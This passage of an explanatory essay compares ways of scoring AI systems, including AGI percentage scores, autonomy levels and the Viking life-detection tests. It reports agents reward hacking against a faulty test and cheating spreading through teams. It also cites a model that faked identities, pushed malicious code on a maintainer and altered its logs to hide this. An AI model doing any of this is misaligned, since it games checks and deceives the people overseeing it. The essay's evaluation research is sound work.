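For governance, such a question may not need an answer, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each dimension to a different decision. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor a system, and efficacy affects how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity makes it harder to check whether the system is doing what people want. Generality helps to decide whether rules for one industry are enough. Waymo needs rules about road safety, while Claude needs rules that work across many industries. Adding up the four levels would hide this difference, because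 Waymo would get 14 and Claude 13.

Efficacy is itself a merged score, which shows how easily criteria get merged even in a profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine how much an agent can change its environment (a little, an intermediate amount or comprehensively) with the kind of environment it is in (simulated, mediated by people or physical). Their grid gives the same results as numbering each list from 1 to 3, adding the two numbers and subtracting 1. An agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot that can make only minor changes to the physical world therefore both get a 3, though many regulators would want to treat them differently.

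Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide and say the weights may need adjusting. The list of environments also has a gap. Software that trades shares on its own has no obvious place in the grid, because it doesn't act in a simulation, through a human intermediary or on physical objects. Claude with tools is hard to place for the same reason, since it can send commands directly to other software.

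### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* goes furthest toward combining criteria and reduces them all to one percentage. It scores AI systems on ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
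| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures are from October 2025. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures are more useful for seeing how the arithmetic works than for judging current systems.

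The total more than doubled between the two models, from 27 to 57, but the scores in three domains didn't change. One was long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, where both models scored zero. A reader who saw only the totals might expect GPT-5 to be about twice as good at everything.

The paper's limitations section describes a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage. Such a system would have a form of amnesia and be much less capable than its total suggests, so the paper recommends reporting the profile as well as the total. It also accepts that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The paper compares intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts up.

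Still, there is a case for adding, because strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another for some jobs, though not all. The paper describes how developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text to hold in working memory, such as all the code for a project. According to the paper, this is expensive and stops working for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, but it does work for shorter tasks.

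### What an average assumes

Suppose system A scores 60 in all ten domains, while system B scores 100 in six domains and 0 in the other four. Both average 60, because extra points in one domain offset an equal number of missing points in another, but most people would hesitate to call A and B equally general.

Another way to combine the scores is to take the minimum, which is 60 for A and 0 for B. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 60 for A. It is 0 for B because a single zero score makes the product zero.

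Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that these methods belong to one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. If a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, when p is 1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 30. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, 18, and as p falls further, it approaches the minimum, 10.

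Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. The proposed score averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, so a system needs to do well under both lenient and strict rules. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

The new score is much more sensitive to the weakest domain than the ordinary average is. Fourati imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage rises from 0 to 30%. The average would increase by only 3 points, but Fourati's score would more than double, to about 55%. The new score seems a better guide to where improvement would help, provided that memory really holds everything else back.

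The exact figures are less trustworthy, because they depend on how zeros are handled. If any domain scores zero, the geometric mean is zero, and negative values of p would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and then reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. If each zero had been replaced with 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been 39% and the final score about 36%. That change would raise the final score by half, though few people would claim they could tell an ability of 0% from one of 1%.

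Strict rules also tend to lower scores when abilities are divided more finely. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning under a weighted average of the domain's five abilities, with full marks on three, half marks on a fourth, and zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean of the same five results is 19%. A finer division is more likely to include a zero, so someone who wants a high score can use broad categories.

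One of Fourati's two further arguments for the measure is that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the 24% and the benchmark scores measure different things, and a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

The other argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another, since people who do well in one domain tend to do well in the rest. But that correlation supports averaging more than a strict rule, because when abilities rise and fall together, few systems have very uneven profiles, and the ordinary average and the geometric mean will rank most of them in the same order. Fourati also mentions that a poor working memory can limit how well people reason, which is better evidence for a strict rule.

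Fourati accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence, and recommends that developers report the ordinary average alongside the stricter score.

### Adding up levels

Many frameworks have only levels, which are ordinal, so adding them up is harder to justify than adding up test scores, which are at least percentages. Suppose a framework has two dimensions with five levels each. System X is at level 1 on one and level 5 on the other, and system Y is at level 3 on both.

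Adding the labels gives a tie, because 1 + 5 and 3 + 3 both equal 6. But the labels only indicate order, so any increasing numbers would describe the levels just as well.

| Value of levels 1, 3 and 5 | Total for X | Total for Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 1, 4, 16 | 17 | 8 | X |
| 1, 15, 20 | 21 | 30 | Y |

Each row respects the order of the levels, and each gives a different answer. In the second row, the top level is far above the middle one. In the third, most of the progress comes earlier, between levels 1 and 3. The framework doesn't determine which is right, so the sum means nothing until someone works out how large the gaps are. Using the labels as numbers is also a choice, because it assumes that all the gaps are equal, usually without anyone saying so.

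Multiplying the values, as a geometric mean does, doesn't help either. The second row would produce a tie (1 × 16 and 4 × 4), and the third would put Y far ahead.

Some comparisons hold whatever the values are. If one system dominates another, it always has the higher total. The minimum also gives a stable answer, since X's lowest level is 1 and Y's is 3 in every row. So does the rule used by Morris and colleagues, which rates a system by the level it reaches on most tasks.

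But the last two methods require a level on one dimension to be comparable with the same level on another. Percentiles of skilled adults are roughly comparable, since someone in the top 10% at chess and someone in the top 10% at translation each outperform about 90% of skilled adults at their task. It is much less clear what level 3 for autonomy has in common with level 3 for generality, so the minimum of a system's agency profile would be hard to interpret.

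### When merging is defensible

Combining criteria into one level does little harm when they are correlated, because the choice of weights then barely affects the ranking. It can still change the order of systems with similar scores, so the common factor in benchmark scores supports a few broad levels better than a ranking of close rivals.

In April 2026, for example, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on its merged index by three points. OpenAI led on five of the main tests but came second to a Google model on three, and GPT-5.5 did worse than other leading models on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Newer models have since overtaken it, but at the time someone who wanted a system to look up drug doses could reasonably have chosen a model with a lower overall rank.

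The other good reason to merge criteria is that the decision being made already fixes how much of one is worth how much of another. In the decathlon, official tables convert times and distances into points, so everyone knows in advance how many centimeters in the long jump make up for a slow 100 meters. The total determines who wins without defining athletic ability. Likewise, a company that needs software to translate its manuals can estimate the cost of fixing each program's mistakes, add the program's price, and compare the options in dollars.

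Many decisions call for a rule other than adding. If a job requires several skills, the decision should depend on the lowest score. A learner driver can't make up for failing the road test with a perfect score on the written one. If any one of several dangers is enough to stop a release, it should depend on the highest score. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but were bad at hacking, an average of the two abilities would make it look safer than it is. Some dangers require two abilities together, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software and then exploiting it for hours without help, so the company should test for the combination.

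The same profile can justify different cutoffs for different people. As Malaterre explains, chemists trying to create life in the laboratory mostly worry about overlooking a very simple living system. Astronomers searching for life on other planets worry more about announcing life where there is none. Given the same profile of a chemical system, the chemists could reasonably count it as a success and the astronomers could reasonably decline to announce it as life. Both groups would need the separate scores to be published, because they could not recover them from a single number.

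## Grading autonomy and agency in their setting

A system's autonomy depends on its setting, much as whether a salary is enough to live on depends on the local rent. A framework that scores autonomy separately from performance and generality can still mislead people if it treats that score as a fact about the system alone. Biologists had the same difficulty with the phrase "self-sustaining".

### Dependence and units

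A useful definition of life as "self-sustaining" has to specify which kinds of dependence it allows, because every organism needs something from outside itself. An oak needs light, water and air. A tapeworm also needs an animal's gut, where it absorbs food that the animal has already digested, and a virus needs a living cell to copy it. If the definition allowed every kind of dependence, viruses would count as alive, and so would the cars in Schmidhuber's essay.

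The two explanations of NASA's wording allow different kinds of dependence. Joyce required a system to contain all the information it needs to evolve, whereas the other explanation excludes anything that relies on an intelligent keeper. The domestic silkworm meets Joyce's condition, but it fails the other because it has lived with people for so long that it can no longer survive in the wild.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, offer another possibility, calling a system autonomous if it keeps rebuilding the structures that organize its own processes, even though its materials come from outside. A tapeworm seems to meet this condition because it builds its own cells from the host's food, but a virus doesn't because it relies on the host cell to build its parts.

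An AI agent that works for a month without help still depends on electricity, a server, a paid account and permission to use other people's software. Calling it autonomous is informative only if the listener knows whose help it can do without and for which tasks.

A definition also has to name its unit, the thing that has or lacks the property. A mule can't evolve, and neither can a single horse, but a population of horses can. Someone who tests one animal for the ability to evolve has picked the wrong unit. People can make the same mistake with AI agents that work in groups, by testing one agent for a property that belongs to the group.

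### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes the setting in its definition of autonomy, which is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after what the user does.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything and call on the agent for help |
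| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions and supply missing passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one imaginary agent, whose model, tools and environment stay the same, and one request for a research report. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user browses the web. At level 3 it draws up a plan and asks which topics deserve more attention. At level 4 it chooses a format for the report and only asks the user to confirm it, and at level 5 it simply delivers the report. As of June 2025, they placed OpenAI's Operator at level 2 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

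They separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day unchecked. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of the agent's capability. By contrast, Lassiter and Bent describe Morris and colleagues as holding that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they progress toward AGI. The two positions are fairly compatible. Greater ability makes it practical to leave a system alone with harder tasks, but people can still choose to supervise it, and a weak system can run unattended if its task is simple enough.

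### One model at two levels

Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle 200 refund requests a day, and the model wrongly grants about two of them. At first, a clerk has to approve each refund the model proposes, which is level 4. Later the shop lets the model pay refunds itself, and staff can only read the log or switch the model off. The system is now at level 5, although the model and its instructions are the same and it would score the same on any test of refund decisions.

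A careful clerk can stop both wrong refunds at level 4, whereas at level 5 the shop pays them. But a clerk who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading them, and then the shop pays the wrong ones at level 4 too. Feng and colleagues list this danger as an open problem. The level describes only the clerk's assigned role, so the shop also needs to know how the clerk behaves. It could find out by adding some obviously wrong refunds and counting how many the clerk rejects.

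Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of company safety policies based on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task entirely on its own. An agent that can earn money without help is about as risky as one that can do so after a user clicks "approve".

They propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool for editing databases, for example, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

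This is a sensible way to attach a grade to a setting, but the test sketched for assigning levels has a flaw. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and gets level 5 if it succeeds. If it fails, a user gives progressively more help, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches the required score. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

An agent can fail the first round because it stops to wait for an approval that never comes, or because it carries on alone and gets the task wrong. The test would put both kinds of agent below level 5, but under Feng and colleagues' definition the second kind belongs at level 5 if it never asks anyone for anything. A reckless agent could therefore get a reassuringly low level by failing the task. Testers could avoid this by recording whether each agent stopped to ask, separately from whether it succeeded.

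The user in this scheme can be another AI. If one agent writes code and a second agent approves it, the first is at level 4 with respect to the second. The pair may still run for weeks without human involvement, so measuring human oversight requires grading the pair as a whole.

### What happened to the driving levels

SAE International's levels of driving automation are the best-known model for such schemes. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and they too depend on what the human has to do. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only warn about hazards, because they neither take over any of the driving nor change the driver's role.

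Up to level 2, the car may steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving, but the person must be ready to take over when alerted. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* explains that the person may get at least a few seconds to prepare, and that cars at levels 4 and 5 never need anyone to take over. Those two levels differ in setting. A level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within one city in reasonable weather, while a level 5 car could do so wherever a person could drive.

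The levels gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary. The US Department of Transportation adopted them in its federal policy on automated vehicles, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*, and China's national standard also has six levels. The line between levels 2 and 3 is probably the most useful part for regulators. It separates cars that a person must supervise from cars that can drive unsupervised, at least for a while.

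SAE revised its J3016 driving automation standard in 2021 partly to address "frequently misunderstood concepts", according to the standard's introduction, quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reported that one aim was to make clear that cars at levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous.

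Manufacturers have added their own labels. Noronha (2026), in *Different levels of ADAS explained*, warns Indian car buyers that terms such as "Level 2+" can easily confuse them about what a car can do. The industry now also uses "L2++", as in the title of Partridge (2026), *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality*. Moving from level 2 to level 3 changes who has to watch the road, and a car can get much better at steering without making that change. The plus signs obscure this by suggesting that a car is most of the way to level 3.

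*智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026) ("Smart driver assistance is not self-driving"), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily, describes two deaths involving driver assistance. In May 2026 a man stopped on a highway to rescue the driver of an overturned van. A car with its cruise assistance on hit and killed him at 106 km/h while its driver was looking at a phone. In March 2025 another car with driver assistance on killed a man who was putting out a warning triangle behind his broken-down vehicle. The court noted that this level 2 system could not recognize or avoid stationary obstacles.

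More than 70% of new passenger cars in China have level 2 assistance. The newspaper accuses some manufacturers of deliberately blurring its limits with slogans such as "hands-off driving". The accusation is plausible, but neither crash shows that a driver misunderstood a level, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars.

Even with clearer labels, a higher level of automation isn't necessarily safer, though its higher number looks like progress. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, points out that drivers who let the car handle minor hazards get less practice but remain responsible for the hardest ones. If their skills decline faster than the automation improves, a partly automated car could become more dangerous in those situations.

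### The advice to give up levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the military stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had paid for, and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. The report also concluded that the military was using too little autonomy.

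The task force's central objection was that a vehicle doesn't have a single level of autonomy. A drone's software might hold the course while an operator chooses what to photograph, which puts the drone at several levels at once, and those levels might change for the landing. The task force thought people had misread Sheridan's early scale. He intended it as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, but military planners had turned it into a series of milestones for developers to reach.

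According to the Defense Science Board, this made developers concentrate on the computer and neglect the people working with it. Their designs coped badly with surprises, and the military had to assign extra staff to fill the gaps. Commanders also imagined machines acting without limits. The task force replied that people supervise every such machine to some degree, and that even a soldier never acts with complete autonomy. It added that the services had wasted time and money reconciling rival definitions, a complaint similar to Machery's about definitions of life.

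It recommended instead that designers ask, for each design, which decisions a computer could take over at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander, and how the division of work changes between the phases of a mission. It also recommended that they state what they are giving up, since software tuned to produce the best plan for expected conditions may do worse in unexpected ones.

The objection about single levels is convincing. The claim that levels caused bad designs is harder to assess, because the task force relied on its own observations and did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. Urgent wartime deployment, which the task force also blamed for many problems, could have produced brittle designs even without levels.

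The Pentagon didn't settle on one view. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) began from the Board's definition and three-part framework. A few months later, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist, Mica Endsley, kept levels but assigned them to individual functions and let them change over time. One of its examples is a system on F-16 fighters that takes control if the plane is about to hit the ground, pulls it up at the last possible instant and returns control to the pilot. That function is fully autonomous for a few seconds on an aircraft that a human otherwise flies.

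Researchers argued about levels again in a 2018 journal issue that Kaber opened. As Kaber summarizes the replies, Endsley found levels useful as one factor in a broader model, and Christopher Wickens wanted to refine them. Missy Cummings thought they helped classify systems but not design them. Neelam Naikar objected that they record only who does each task, not who else could do it, which matters when people and machines have to swap jobs. Sheridan himself doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, according to EE World's *Researchers Challenge the Levels of Automation Framework in Automated Vehicles*.

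Defenders can point to experiments in which the degree of automation predicted how people performed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation reduced people's workload and improved routine results, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Kaber and Endsley used a ten-level scale and found that people did best at low to intermediate levels.

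Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether such data can guide decisions in complex workplaces and whether the models predict much there. Kaber recommends using levels early on, to sketch which jobs could go to the machine, and more detailed methods once there is a prototype to test.

Levels withstand the Board's main objection if people apply them to one function at a time. The online shop might let its model pay refunds under $50, have it ask a clerk about larger ones, and leave closing accounts entirely to staff. Those functions are at levels 5, 4 and 1. A single level for the whole system would not show how much the model can spend before anyone checks, which is what matters most to the shop.

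### One agent or many

Testers usually examine AI agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether a lone agent's good behavior carries over to groups. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

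Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests.

| Setting | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, with that sentence and an empty record | 33% (133 of 408) |
| In a team, without that sentence and with an empty record | 6% (4 of 68) |
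| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would badly underestimate how often these agents cheat in a team. But belonging to a team made little difference by itself. In teams of 256 with no record to read, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. The first-round cheating came from one sentence about acceptance, which had a similar effect on lone agents.

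Whether agents cheated depended largely on what they read, even when it was presented as their own work. When Vaid showed agents a cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 copied it, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Agents also learned from cheats that had failed. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

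Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

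The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may also depend on the setting. The results show that testing an agent alone can wrongly predict how it behaves in a group. They don't measure how often cheating would start and spread in an ordinary company, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

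A certificate for an agent that will work in a team should therefore cover both the agent's tools and what it can read from other agents. Testers could put a few examples of bad behavior into the shared record and see whether the agent imitates them.

Even this still measures individual agents. Some properties may belong only to the group, as the ability to evolve belongs to a population. Philosophers have long argued over whether a corporation can act in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts how Peter French held that a company's decision procedures turn its members' separate intentions into a corporate decision, while Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. An evaluator can measure what a team of agents does together without settling this dispute. If one agent finds a customer's password and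 another uses it, testing each agent separately could miss the theft.

### Does agency require life?

So far we have assumed that AI systems can have some degree of agency. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that only living things are agents and that people should stop using the term "AI agent".

Jaeger starts from the premise that a true agent sets its own goals. An organism can do this because it continually manufactures itself, a property that biologists call autopoiesis. Its first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Setting goals in this sense doesn't require thought, so a bacterium that swims toward food counts as an agent. An algorithm gets its goals, data and computing environment from people, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on someone else's behalf, even when it drives a car.

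He gives two further differences. In an organism, the physical parts and the instructions are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and they have to work out what the problem is, while algorithms operate in a "small world", where everything is already defined as data.

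The first step is the most important and the easiest to dispute. Where a goal came from and how a system pursues it are separate questions. A sheepdog herds sheep because people bred and trained it to, but it chooses its own route around the flock. Jaeger could answer that the dog also has goals of its own, such as eating and staying alive, and that an algorithm has none. That difference is real, but whether an agent needs goals of its own depends on the definition. Fourie describes a rival definition from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, which requires an agent to interact with its environment, change its state without an outside prompt and change the rules by which it does so. Software could meet all three conditions without manufacturing itself.

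Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks and calls this mimicry, so better performance couldn't refute his claim. For the same reason, evaluators can learn little from the claim about how dangerous a system is. Fourie cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos 5. The model invented several fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Jaeger could say that the model was only pursuing a goal people had given it, but the maintainer would still need protection.

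López-Díaz and Gershenson try to turn the dispute into something that people can test. They complain that some theories make agency too easy to achieve. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable behavior, so if stability were enough, they would all be agents. Other theories treat agency as a basic feature of life and don't explain how it could have emerged from simpler matter. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions:

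- Autonomy is rebuilding one's own organizing structures from outside materials.
- Goal-directedness is acting in ways that favor one's own survival.
- Agency is adjusting in advance to what is likely to happen, using an ability to anticipate that comes from within the system.
- Open-endedness is changing what one can sense, do and need, so that new ways of surviving become possible.

They don't present these as a ladder. Some of the arrangements they compare can't be ranked, because each has something the other lacks. They also expect exceptions. They propose measurable signs of the conditions, which they call provisional, and want the framework to apply to artificial systems as well as cells. This makes their account easier to criticize than Jaeger's, but it remains a theory until people find that the proposed signs separate real cases as it predicts.

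They mean something very different by "autonomy" than Feng and colleagues do. A level 5 software agent needs nothing from its user, but it isn't biologically autonomous because it doesn't rebuild the chips it runs on. A bacterium in a laboratory dish is biologically autonomous, even though a technician decides what it eats and when it dies. Using one field's test to judge the other field's kind of autonomy would misclassify both the agent and the bacterium.

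Biologists also disagree about whether they need the concept of agency at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, an essay from July 2026, reports a dispute that James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne sharpened in 2025 by calling biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that the word either renames something biologists already study or suggests a mysterious force. Someone who says that a hare dodged a fox "because of its agency" hasn't explained anything. DiFrisco also thinks nobody can test whether an organism devised its own goals, unless it can report on its mental states. (Even that exception would be hard to apply to a language model, which can produce such reports because it learned from text by people who have mental states.)

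Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defend the concept of agency, which they define as a living system's capacity to take part in its own maintenance by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They say agency needn't involve consciousness, and that the concept draws attention to what gene-based explanations tend to miss, such as how organisms interact with their surroundings. Sultan considers it a testable hypothesis. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for flexible behavior, which biologists have always recognized.

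Henry Potter, who works on the problem with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks the way forward is to develop indicators for different dimensions of agency, according to Quanta Magazine. The critics' challenge would still apply to those indicators, and it applies equally to AI. An evaluator may already know which tools a system has, what it may do without approval and what it reads from other systems. An agency level is worth adding only if it helps the evaluator predict what the system will do better than those facts alone.

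## Turning criteria into tests

A framework can't sort systems until someone turns its criteria into tests. For example, "works without supervision" has to become a set of tasks, a time limit and a pass mark. People then usually look only at the score, so if the test measures something other than the criterion, the framework will sort systems by that instead. Similarly, in 1976 scientists largely settled the question of whether there was life on Mars with an instrument that nobody had designed as a test for life.

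### The Viking experiments

Each of the two Viking landers ran three biology experiments on Martian soil. All three tested for metabolism, but each was based on a different guess about what Martian microbes would do.

The Labeled Release experiment, designed by Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, tested for microbes that eat. It dripped a weak solution of nutrients containing radioactive carbon onto the soil, so that a detector would pick up radioactivity if anything digested the nutrients and gave off gas. The Gas Exchange experiment tested for something like breathing. It exposed the soil first to moisture and then to a much richer mixture of nutrients, and measured changes in the surrounding gases. The Pyrolytic Release experiment tested for microbes that take carbon from the air, as plants do. It kept soil under a lamp for five days with radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide,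 then baked the soil to check whether any of that carbon had ended up in organic matter.

The landers repeated the experiments on soil that they had first heated enough to kill any microbe like those on Earth. If living things had caused a result, heating the soil should have prevented it.

| Experiment | Result | Result with preheated soil |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Release | Radioactive gas soon after the first drops | Almost no gas |
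| Gas Exchange | A burst of oxygen when the soil became damp | Oxygen again |
| Pyrolytic Release | A small amount of carbon taken up in most runs | Much less, but still some |

The Labeled Release experiment gave the result its designers had hoped to see from living soil. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, wrote in 1978 that without the other instruments, scientists would almost certainly have taken it as "presumptive evidence of biology" (quoted in Cleland and Chyba).

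But a second dose of nutrients, which microbes should also have eaten, produced no new burst of gas. A reactive chemical in the soil would explain this, because the first dose could have used it up. Levin replied that heating the soil to only about 50 °C greatly weakened the reaction, and that few of the proposed chemicals would break down at that temperature.

### The instrument that settled it

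The landers also carried a gas chromatograph mass spectrometer (GCMS) to study the soil's chemistry. It heated soil to as much as 500 °C and identified the molecules that boiled off. It found water, carbon dioxide and traces of two chlorine compounds, which the team attributed to cleaning solvents from Earth. It found no organic molecules from Mars, and all known life is made of organic molecules.

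In practice, this made the GCMS a test for life based on a biochemical definition. Most scientists concluded that the Labeled Release experiment had detected an oxidizing chemical. Cleland and Chyba call the GCMS result "psychologically powerful", whether or not people interpreted it correctly.

The reasoning depended on an easily missed change from "life contains organic molecules" to "life contains organic molecules in amounts that this instrument can detect". According to work from 2001 that Cleland and Chyba cite, the GCMS would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so a million of them make up only about a millionth of the soil's weight. Fertile garden soil has a billion or more bacteria per gram and would have passed easily, but the driest deserts on Earth have far fewer.

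The GCMS result was also suspicious because meteorites carry organic molecules to Mars, so the soil should have contained some even if nothing had ever lived there. Cleland and Chyba mention a proposed explanation, that oxidation turned the meteorite material into compounds that don't boil off easily.

### Perchlorate

In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a chlorine salt, in soil near the Martian north pole. Perchlorate is fairly unreactive when cold, but when heated it releases oxygen, which burns organic matter. So the GCMS may have destroyed the molecules it was meant to detect by heating them.

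Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues tested this in 2010 by adding perchlorate to soil from the Atacama Desert in Chile and heating it. Most of the organic matter turned into water and carbon dioxide, and a little turned into the same two chlorine compounds that Viking had found. They concluded that Viking had probably detected Martian organics after all. Klaus Biemann, who had led the GCMS team, and Jeffrey Bada defended the original explanation. Since then, the Curiosity rover has found organic molecules in Martian mudstone more than three billion years old, though these could have come from meteorites or from chemical reactions that don't involve life.

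The discovery of perchlorate weakened the main argument against life in the Viking soil, but it also provided a better chemical explanation for the main evidence of life, the Labeled Release result. In 2013 Richard Quinn and colleagues reported that radiation breaks perchlorate down into more reactive compounds, which can release gas from the Viking nutrients.

Most scientists still favor a chemical explanation, but Levin maintained until his death in 2021 that his experiment had found life. The dispute is hard to settle with the old data, and no later lander has tested Martian soil for metabolism.

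### Construct validity

Psychologists had a name for this kind of problem two decades before Viking. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have to argue that a questionnaire or a set of puzzles measures it. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a property a "construct". A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property people say it measures.

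Samuel Messick later described two main ways for a test to fall short. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a driving test does if it never takes place at night. It can also respond to something irrelevant. A mathematics exam full of long word problems partly measures reading. The GCMS had the first fault, because it could not detect very sparse life. If most scientists are right about the Labeled Release experiment, it had the second fault, because it responded to soil chemistry as well as to life.

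A test can be reliable and still have poor construct validity. The Labeled Release experiment gave similar results at two landing sites thousands of kilometers apart, which shows that the reaction was real but doesn't show what caused it. Likewise, people can be wrong about what a benchmark measures even if an AI model gets the same score every time.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, tested about 500 members of the public who had no special experience with puzzles, and found that people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for one model because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

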